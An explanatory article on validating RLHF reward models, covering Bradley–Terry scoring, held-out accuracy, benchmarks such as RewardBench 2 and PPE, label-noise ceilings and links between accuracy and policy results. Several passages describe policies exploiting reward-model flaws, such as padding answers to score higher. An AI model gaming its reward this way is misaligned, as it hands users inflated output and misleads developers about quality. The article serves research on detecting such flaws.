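# Validating reward models: accuracy on held-out preferences and the coherence of what they learned

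## What reward models do and what it means to validate one

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use it in place of human judgement because training a chatbot requires scoring far more responses than people could read. They pay people to compare a limited number of responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and use it to score everything else. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

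The policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake, so a developer has good reason to check the reward model before training the policy. One check is to keep some human comparisons out of the reward model's training and count how often it ranks the two responses as the person did. Another is to find out what the scores depend on and whether they should. A reward model can pass either check and fail the other.

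### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI set out the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and compared model outputs. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the example answers, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its responses got higher scores from the reward model.

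The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one the person preferred. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36, and each response appears in several pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch.

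A label records which response won and nothing more. Getting from wins to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strength is written as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative, this becomes

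P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

and the developer minimises its average over the dataset. If the preferred response leads by two points, the loss is about 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is about 2.13. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little influence, and most of the pressure comes from pairs it gets wrong or nearly wrong. The network itself is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. That makes it a scalar reward model, one that gives a score and no reasons.

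The loss doesn't depend on why the person preferred one response. A reward model can lower it by using any property that helps separate preferred responses from rejected ones, whether or not that property makes a response better. Generative reward models are language models that write out some reasons before giving a verdict, but developers often train them on the verdict alone.

The formula also leaves part of the score undetermined. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and, in the usual form of RLHF, the same best policy. So if a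 poem scores 4 and an answer about tax scores 1, that is no evidence that the poem is better. Developers fix the zero point by convention (OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero), but shifting all scores by the same amount does not make them comparable across prompts. A validator should compare responses to the same prompt, because pooling raw scores across prompts mixes in an offset for each prompt that the labels don't determine.

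Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, calls the Bradley–Terry assumption a useful approximation that worked early on and stuck. The classical theory concerns players who each have their own strength, as in a chess league. A reward model uses one network to score every possible prompt and response, so the classical guarantees do not carry over directly, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Human preferences are another problem because they shift with context and framing, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of the same course. Single scores also cannot reproduce circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which he says can arise on complicated questions.

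### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-n: sample n responses from the policy, score them all and keep the highest. The policy itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it, by adjusting its weights to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ initial policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem. The best policy takes the initial probability of each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the total is one. With β at 0.5, a response that scores one point above another becomes about seven times likelier relative to it than before. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. (A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in the rescaling, which is why it cannot affect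 the result.)

Both methods move the output away from what the initial policy typically produces. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the distance for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning typically moves much farther by this measure, since each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. However, Gao and colleagues warn against using the distance to compare the two methods.

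This movement matters because the reward model learned from typical responses but is then used to pick out extreme ones. Most of OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT, for example, used samples from the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues illustrate the danger with answer length. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better in general. Selecting on its score then produces answers longer than any the labellers saw, at lengths where extra words no longer help. Selection also favours chance errors that raise the score, so the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates may be excellent or merely overrated.

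The KL penalty is partly a defence against this. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) included it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to keep the policy from drifting towards outputs too different from those the reward model had seen in training. The defence is limited, because true quality can still level off or fall with enough optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured this effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from it.

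### The two criteria

Held-out accuracy is the percentage of preference pairs kept out of training for which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) counts each such pair as a win and reports the percentage of wins. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the difference between the scores, so doubling every score would not change accuracy, but it would change the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns.

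A realistic accuracy for a reward model can look low. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were not trained on 69.6% of the time, and the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

Explanatory coherence is harder to pin down. It is the degree to which a reward model's scores follow from identifiable features or reasons that fit together and match the reasons for preferring a response. It breaks into three questions:

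- Can anyone name what drives the score?
- Are the named drivers the real ones?
- Are they good reasons for preferring a response?

This is a working definition. The philosopher Paul Thagard uses the same phrase for a theory of how hypotheses and evidence support one another, and research on reward models uses several other terms, each covering part of this definition. Interpretability research mostly concerns naming drivers and finding evidence that they are real. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures "rationale consistency", which is how many of the specific reasons given by human experts also appear in the model's list. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "reasoning fidelity" for the agreement between a generative reward model's written reasons and those in a reference judgement.

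Lai and colleagues use the term "spurious correctness" for a right verdict reached for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One response sympathises and offers a few tips in a bulleted list, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic response, which a held-out test would count as a success, but it gives the bulleted list as its reason.

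Both measures compare a model's written reasons with good reasons, but neither establishes that the written reasons produced the verdict. A model could write a good paragraph about empathy but actually choose a response because of its bullet points. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction for reasoning in general. A chain of reasoning can reach the right answer while misrepresenting how the model got there, or it can accurately record a mistake, and its persuasiveness is a separate question. Accuracy is little help in judging whether the stated reasons produced the answer. *RFEval* (2026), a test of reasoning models (not reward models in particular), found no reliable relation between how often a model was right and how far its stated reasoning determined its answer.

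The term "fidelity", used on its own, is best kept for how closely an explanation of a reward model reproduces or causally accounts for its actual scores. An explanation can have high fidelity even when the reward model it describes is poor. For example, if length really does drive the scores, then "it rewards length" is an accurate explanation.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer holds out 1,000 preference pairs, and in 700 of them the preferred response is the longer one. The developer can choose between two reward models. The length model scores responses only by length, with longer responses scoring higher. The quality model scores responses by quality, but imperfectly, and agrees with 70% of the labels whether the preferred response is the longer or the shorter one.

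| Held-out pairs | Length model correct | Quality model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 700 with the longer response preferred | 700 | 490 |
| 300 with the shorter response preferred | 0 | 210 |
| All 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| 600 balanced for length | 300 (50%) | 420 (70%) |

The two models are equally accurate on the full set, although they disagree on 420 of the 1,000 pairs. The last row uses all 300 pairs in which the shorter response won and 300 drawn at random from the other 700. Length doesn't predict the label in this subset, so the length model's accuracy falls to chance. The quality model's accuracy doesn't change on average.

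The difference would matter once either model was used to select responses or train a policy. Best-of-16 with the length model returns the longest of sixteen responses, even if it has little content. Reinforcement learning against the length model teaches the policy to pad its responses. With the quality model, padding raises the score only if it makes the response better. The quality model still makes mistakes, and a policy may find and exploit some of them, but rewarding length itself is not one of them.

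Length is a spurious feature in this example by design, but in real cases longer answers often do contain more of what the reader wanted. Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained policy wrote longer summaries than the human-written references, and that controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred its summaries by about five percentage points, to about 65%. How much of the advantage due to length was undeserved depends on how one weighs brevity against coverage.

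Developers can also balance the training data. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), an account of how one Chinese chatbot was trained, describes sorting preference pairs into buckets by length and balancing them, with finer buckets removing more of the bias. Balancing, in training or in testing, only works if somebody already suspects the feature. A third reward model that scored responses by their bullet points could also reach 70% on both the full and the length-balanced pairs, if bulleted responses won 70% of the time at every length. The balanced test would rule out a preference for length without revealing the preference for bullet points.

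## Measuring accuracy on held-out preferences

To measure held-out accuracy, a developer splits the preference data, removes anything the reward model may already have seen, decides what counts as a right answer, scores the responses and reports the results by domain. Each step affects what the final percentage means.

### Preparing the test pairs

The split between training and test data should keep all the pairs from one prompt together. When the pairs come from a ranking of several responses, a random split would put some of them on each side. If the reward model learns in training that A beat B and B beat C, it can rank A above C in the test just by memorizing those three responses.

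Splitting the data by labeller as well shows how much the reward model depends on the tastes of particular people. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT reached 72.4% accuracy on labellers in the training group and 69.6% on labellers outside it.

Even after the split, copies of test prompts may remain in the reward model's training data or in the data used to train the language model it was built on. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They also checked that no prompt overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. Developers run those tests on the policy after training, so shared prompts would exaggerate how well *RewardBench 2* predicts training results.

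Benchmarks also become less reliable with use, because developers select models that score well on them. Malik and colleagues compared scores on their benchmark with scores on the original *RewardBench*, which Lambert and colleagues had released the year before. The scores agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik's team had trained, possibly because the other developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

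The labels can record either which response people preferred or which response is correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds in a benchmark called PPE. The human-preference part has 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous chatbots. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from standard tests of maths, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from the same chatbot, and the tests' own checking programs mark each response right or wrong.

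Human votes cover qualities that no program can check, such as tone, but voters also reward style. Correctness labels are less affected by style. A baseline that Frick and colleagues list as "NaiveVerbosityModel" picked the correct response only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. However, correctness labels exist only for questions with a checkable answer, and using them as preference labels assumes that people would always prefer the correct response.

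The source of the wrong responses also matters. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the rejected responses in the chat portion of the RM-Bench benchmark are good answers with factual errors inserted. When Malik and colleagues tried different ways of building their factuality test, reward models were worst at detecting errors that chatbots had made without being asked to. A test built from inserted errors therefore probably overstates how well a reward model catches a real policy's mistakes.

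### Turning scores into a result

RewardBench 2 mostly replaces pairs with sets of four responses, one of them correct, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores that response highest. Random guessing then gets 25% instead of the 50% it gets on pairs, which leaves a wider range of scores for separating weak reward models from good ones.

A reward model's pairwise accuracy does not determine its accuracy on the four-way test, where it must score one correct response above three incorrect ones. A model that scores the correct response above the incorrect one in 90% of pairwise comparisons can get anywhere from 70% to 90% on the four-way test. It gets 70% if each mistake falls on a different prompt and 90% if the mistakes come three to a prompt.

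Generative reward models can pick the best of the four responses or rate each one from 1 to 10. Ratings often tie, so Malik and colleagues give half a point when the correct response ties for first with one other. They tried both methods on each generative model and reported the better result, which slightly favours generative models over scalar ones.

Some questions have several equally good answers, and the part of RewardBench 2 named Ties covers these. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. The Ties score combines two tests:

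- Does every correct answer score higher than every incorrect one?
- Is the gap between correct and incorrect answers larger than the spread among the correct ones?

Suppose a reward model scores red 5.0, green 4.6 and blue 4.5, all correct answers, and brown 2.0. The spread among the correct answers is 0.5 and the gap down to brown is 2.5, so the model passes both tests. If red scored 9.0 and brown 4.0 instead, the order would still be right, but the spread would be 4.5 and the gap only 0.5. Reinforcement learning with those scores would push the policy much harder towards always answering "red" than towards avoiding "brown".

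Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the reward model is. A reward model is calibrated if its Bradley–Terry probabilities match how often responses win. For example, among pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response should win about 80% of the time. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

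A reward model that is right on 75% of pairs but always gives its choice a 95% probability would have a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95², or about 0.23. That is hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% every time. Multiplying all its scores by 0.37 would lower the probability to 75% and the Brier score to 0.19 without changing any ranking. The scale also matters in training, since doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Frick and colleagues also report a Brier score, but for a reward model's ranking of whole chatbots.

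### What the main benchmarks contain

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. The table gives Malik and colleagues' published results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model with the highest average, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model used as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
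| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | The response with the right answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | The response that declines a request it should not fulfil | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | The response that addresses the question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
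| Ties | 102 | Any correct answer over any incorrect one | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Skywork is ahead by almost five points on average but twelve points behind on maths, so the average would mislead a developer training a maths tutor. Domain scores also reflect the training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama model on two preference datasets. Training on one dataset gave 92.3% on Focus and 62.5% on Factuality, while training on the other gave 76.2% and 75.4%. The average scores differed by about a point.

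RM-Bench tests whether reward models can judge content when style varies. It has 1,327 prompts. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), each prompt has three chosen and three rejected responses, which form easy, normal and hard comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* counts 529 maths prompts and 228 code prompts. The safety prompts include 157 that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right response to these is to help.

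In the human-preference part of PPE, the only answer key is the human votes. It covers more than 121 languages, and its accuracy figure excludes votes for a tie. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, released in 2025, also records human choices, but from recruited annotators. It covers general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks.

A good score on RewardBench 2 is weak evidence about which of two competent reward models better predicts what people will choose. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.96 with RM-Bench scores and 0.89 with accuracy on PPE's human preferences. But three of the 17 were deliberately made bad by training on flipped labels, and almost any benchmark would rank those last. For the other 14, the correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.78 and 0.46. Those 14 all scored between 59.5%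 and 63.5% on PPE's human preferences, while their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 72.6.

More recent models have not moved far beyond these scores. *Skill-RM* (2026) presents a generative reward model built on Qwen3.5-27B that scores 85.0 on RewardBench 2 and 91.5 on RM-Bench. In the same comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 and 92.8. These are among the strongest published results.

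A developer with a narrower purpose may need a more specialised benchmark. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists benchmarks for instruction-following, images, retrieval and agents, and argues that results depend heavily on the task and domain. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticises general benchmarks for measuring mainly correctness or usefulness for alignment, and little of what different users prefer.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

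If a reward model gets 75% of 1,000 pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or 1.37 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 2.7 points either way. This assumes the pairs are independent, which pairs that share a prompt are not. A safer method is to resample prompts many times, keeping each prompt's pairs together, and see how much the accuracy varies.

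The margin can differ greatly within one benchmark. For Skywork, the same formula gives about 7 points either way on the 160 instruction-following prompts and about 1 point on the 495 Focus prompts. Because RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, the small ones add most of the uncertainty. Instruction following, Math and Ties have 24% of the prompts but contribute about 90% of the sampling variance in Skywork's average, if the Ties score is treated as a simple percentage. That average has a margin of about 2.1 points, so the published averages are not enough to tell whether a model scoring 85.0 is better than one scoring 84.1.

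Two reward models tested on the same pairs call for a paired comparison. Suppose one gets 77% of 1,000 pairs right and the other 75%. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the difference, which makes a 2-point lead look like noise. But pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, provide no information about which is better. Only the disagreements count:

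z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

where b is the number of pairs that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. This is McNemar's test. If they disagree on 100 pairs and split them 60 to 40, z = 20/10 = 2, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. An exact calculation gives a p-value of about 0.057, just short of it, so this result is borderline. If the models instead disagreed on 400 pairs and split them 210 to 190, the lead would still be 2 points but z would be only 1.

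Developers should publish results for each pair as well as the totals. They should also keep some pairs unused until the end of development. If a developer tests 20 equally good reward models on the same 1,000 pairs and keeps the one that scores highest, its measured accuracy will exceed its true accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points on average if the models' errors are independent, and by less if they overlap.

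### The ceiling set by noisy labels

People disagree about which response is better, so even a perfect reward model would fail to match some of their labels. How high could it score? In the simplest model, every pair has a truly better response, and each annotator picks the wrong one with probability e, independently of everyone else. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

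If they agree 73% of the time, e is about 0.16. A perfect reward model would then match a single annotator's label about 84% of the time.

The often-quoted ceiling of 84% is the most optimistic estimate because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is unrealistic. At the other extreme, annotators could all agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time overall, but no model could predict the random choices better than chance, so the ceiling would be 73%. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between 73% and 84%, as long as the annotators come from the same population and choose independently.

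OpenAI reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and that a second group, who produced none of it, agreed on 77.3%. In the earlier summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. An agreement rate of 77% implies a ceiling on reward model accuracy between 77% and 87%. A rate of 72.6% implies one between about 73% and 84%, so OpenAI's reward models, at 69.6%, may have been anywhere from three to about 14 points below their ceiling.

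Annotators can also agree because they share a bias. If most of them favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing, they will agree more often, and the formula, which infers accuracy from agreement, will overestimate theirs. A reward model that learns this bias can score higher than one that always picks the better response. Collecting more labels per pair would help separate hard pairs from careless labelling, but it would not expose a bias that all the annotators share.

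Reward models can reach higher accuracy on correctness labels than on preference labels, because checks such as unit tests give consistent results. Correctness labels can still be wrong. For the factuality prompts in RewardBench 2, GPT-4o judged which responses were accurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four. Malik and colleagues threw out the roughly 30% of prompts on which the two models disagreed. The remaining labels are probably more accurate, but this filtering removed many of the hardest cases and kept any labels that both models got wrong.

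### Surface cues in RewardBench 2

A reward model may be able to match accurate labels without good judgement. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. They had GPT-4o read examples without labels and propose patterns, each as a short program that returns true or false, such as whether a response has more than 300 words. They then ran the programs on the data, looked for associations with the labels, and kept the patterns whose associations held up on a separate 30% of the examples.

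They found 163 such patterns in Focus alone. Of the responses longer than 300 words, 82% were rejected ones, compared with 75% of all responses in Focus, where three of every four are wrong by design. The odds of rejection were 6.39 times as high for these longer responses as for shorter ones. Together with the 82% figure, this implies that about 58% of the shorter responses were right, compared with 18% of the longer ones. Having more than three bullet points was almost as strong a sign of a wrong response.

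Ravuru and Srivastava connect this with the format bias that other researchers have found in reward models. However, that bias usually favours long, heavily formatted responses, and a reward model with it would lose points on Focus. A reward model can instead score well on Focus by favouring shorter responses, so a developer who saw a high score might wrongly conclude that the model had no length bias.

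In Safety, the odds that a response was the chosen one were 25.5 times as high if it contained words such as "sorry". This cue is harder to call spurious, because refusals often include an apology and refusing is usually the right behaviour in these examples. But Malik and colleagues built every Safety item from one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that favoured refusals on every prompt would do well. Testing such a model on the harmless prompts in RM-Bench would reveal the problem.

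The cues elsewhere are more mixed:

- In Math, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" went with correct answers. It may simply be a habit of one of the stronger chatbots that wrote the responses.
- In Factuality, responses with section headings were more likely to be the accurate ones.
- In Ties, naming a Harry Potter house went with correct answers, presumably because a prompt asked for one.
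- In precise instruction following, none of 95 candidate patterns held up. Malik and colleagues took all four responses to each of these prompts from the same chatbot, which may have removed differences in style. With only 160 prompts, weak cues would also be hard to detect.

The search covered only the data, so it doesn't show whether any reward model uses these cues. Ravuru and Srivastava did check this for other text classifiers. They found ten cues in the data for a task about whether one sentence follows from another, then edited the cues out to see whether predictions changed. The models BERT and RoBERTa relied on nine and six of the cues, respectively, but neither relied on the cue with the strongest association.

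A developer can measure how well shortcuts work on a test set by ranking its responses on a single feature, such as length, number of bullet points or the presence of an apology. If that ranking matches the recorded preferences well above chance, a reward model could reach the same accuracy without judging quality. To find out whether it does, the developer needs to change the feature while keeping the quality of the response the same.

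## Does accuracy predict how training turns out?

Measuring held-out accuracy takes little compute. A developer with ten candidate reward models could instead train a policy with each and compare the results, but that takes far more compute and time. Accuracy can replace this comparison only if more accurate reward models lead to better policies. They usually do with best-of-n sampling. The link is weaker with reinforcement learning, and one experiment found no link among reward models of moderate to good accuracy.

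### Policy regret

Policy regret measures how much quality a policy loses because it learned from an imperfect reward model. The definition assumes a true reward, a function that scores every response as it deserves. Let J(π) be the average true reward of the responses that policy π gives. Among all the policies within a fixed KL distance of the initial policy, some policy has the highest J and some other has the lowest. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define

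regret(π) = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min).

A regret of 0 means that no policy within that distance is better, and a regret of 1 means that none is worse. The formula is hard to use, because nobody knows the best policy within a given distance and training doesn't stop neatly at a chosen one. Wen's team therefore compute a substitute, the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

NDR = (J(π_proxy) − J(π_0)) / (J(π_true) − J(π_0)).

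Here π_0 is the initial policy, π_proxy is the policy after training with the reward model under test, and π_true is the policy after training with the true reward under the same settings. Suppose the average true reward is 2.0 for the initial policy, 3.0 after training with the true reward, and 2.6 after training with the reward model. The NDR is then 0.6, which means that training with the reward model produced 60% of the gain from training with the true reward. A higher NDR is better, despite the word "drop". A negative NDR means that training with the reward model made the policy worse. The ratio can also exceed 1, since training with the true reward doesn't always find the best policy.

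People can't score enough responses to supply the true reward, so researchers usually treat one reward model's scores as the true reward and test how well other reward models work as substitutes, as Gao and colleagues did in 2022. This makes the "true" reward measurable, but it comes from a neural network with flaws of its own.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 8B model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 pairings. They then optimised a policy towards each reward model, once using best-of-n with n = 1,280 and once using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty.

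The Spearman correlation between accuracy and NDR was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies with quite different NDRs.

Wen's team measured how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate of the nine substitutes. They scored that choice by the reciprocal of the resulting policy's rank, so the best policy counts 1, the second best 1/2 and the third best 1/3. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for picking at random. Accuracy was therefore a useful guide, but the most accurate reward model often wasn't the best one.

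How well accuracy predicted NDR depended somewhat on the choice of test pairs. For best-of-n, it predicted best when the preferred responses were of medium quality and the rejected ones were worse. For PPO, it predicted best when the preferred responses were of high quality and the rejected ones were of medium quality. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so errors among very good responses matter more. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Taking the test responses from the policy's starting model did not consistently help.

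With best-of-n, accuracy predicted results better when it was measured on the same subject matter. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on maths, while accuracy on the other categories had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. With PPO, the correlation for maths fell to 0.15, possibly because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the policy answers the others.

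Calibration error correlated only weakly with best-of-n results (0.17) and hardly at all with PPO results (0.06). A developer may want calibrated probabilities for other reasons, but calibration is a poor way to choose a reward model for training.

The PPO result varied with the KL penalty. In separate runs with the same reward models, Spearman's correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. A moderate penalty may make training more predictable by keeping the policy near its starting point. But the run with no penalty should have repeated the main experiment, where the correlation was 0.61, so differences of about 0.1 may be noise. The 90 pairings also come from only ten reward models and ten policies per method, so they are much less informative than 90 separate experiments.

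Flipping labels at random produces an unusual kind of bad reward model. Reward models in practice differ in their training data, size and tendencies. When Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well than across reward models of different sizes. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data were too close in accuracy to tell apart. Developers often have to compare models that are similarly close, since they can reject one trained on largely flipped labels without a benchmark.

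### Human votes on trained policies

Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies instead of relying on an artificial true reward. They chose nine popular general-purpose reward models that scored well on RewardBench. For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each reward model scored all 16. They then built training pairs for each reward model, using its highest-scoring response as the preferred one and a response from a randomly chosen place in its ranking as the rejected one. The random places were the same for all nine models, so the datasets differed only because the models scored the responses differently.

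The team then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without sampling new responses during training. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine resulting policies and three Llama models that the team had not trained further, casting 12,190 votes.

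The best policy, trained with the reward model Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216, and the worst scored 1172. On Chatbot Arena's scale, that gap means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which all nine policies started from, scored 1178, slightly higher than four of them. The margins of error are about 10 points either way, so it is unclear whether the reward models behind those four did any harm, but they clearly didn't help much. One of them was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine reward models.

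Accuracy on the human-preference part of PPE was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. PPE's other measures did worse, and one of them, how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots, had almost no relation to the outcome. Frick's team think accuracy does better because it measures individual choices, while a ranking of chatbots averages thousands of them. Scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation with the votes. But the researchers had selected all nine reward models from among RewardBench's high scorers, so this doesn't mean that higher RewardBench scores go with worse judgement in general.

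A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories was more informative than its average accuracy. The researchers divided the human-preference data into categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts. As they gave more weight to a reward model's lowest category scores, accuracy correlated more strongly with the votes, peaking at 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak, and the average alone would not reveal such a weakness.

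The correlation of 0.77 is imprecise because it comes from only nine reward models, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. It was also the highest of many correlations Frick and colleagues calculated. Users of the same website supplied both the test labels and the final votes, so a shared taste in style could explain part of the agreement. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the correlations for the human-preference data fell slightly, while those for the correctness data did not change.

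### Best-of-n and PPO with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they had 113 reward models each pick from 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on example answers. They scored the picks on seven tests, including maths, coding, trivia and instruction-following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result was 0.87. Scores in the Factuality domain predicted the results best, and scores in the Math domain predicted maths and coding results especially well.

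These conditions favoured a high correlation. The reward models varied widely in quality, and the team deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. Stronger chatbots got so many of the 16 responses right that a good reward model had little room to improve the result. The benchmark would probably be less useful for predicting the gains from best-of-n with a policy that already does well.

The team ran PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model each time. They scored each trained model by its average over nine tests, on which the starting model averaged 54.1.

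| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built the same way but trained on flipped labels | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu but trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

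(The last two columns average over different sets of tests, so a PPO result above a best-of-16 result doesn't mean that PPO worked better.)

Within the first group, reward models with higher benchmark scores didn't produce better PPO results. The reward model with the lowest score, 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one with the highest, 68.5, produced a policy that scored 59.8. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation in this group is about −0.26, which with nine models is indistinguishable from zero. The same benchmark scores correlated at about 0.71 with the best-of-16 results, although much of that correlation comes from the weakest model.

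Accuracy did help identify very bad reward models. Training with one that scored 22.1 on RewardBench 2, below the 25% expected from guessing, left the policy's performance roughly unchanged. Training with the worst, which scored 6.1, lowered the policy's score to 38.0. A developer could use the benchmark to reject bad candidates without trusting it to rank the rest.

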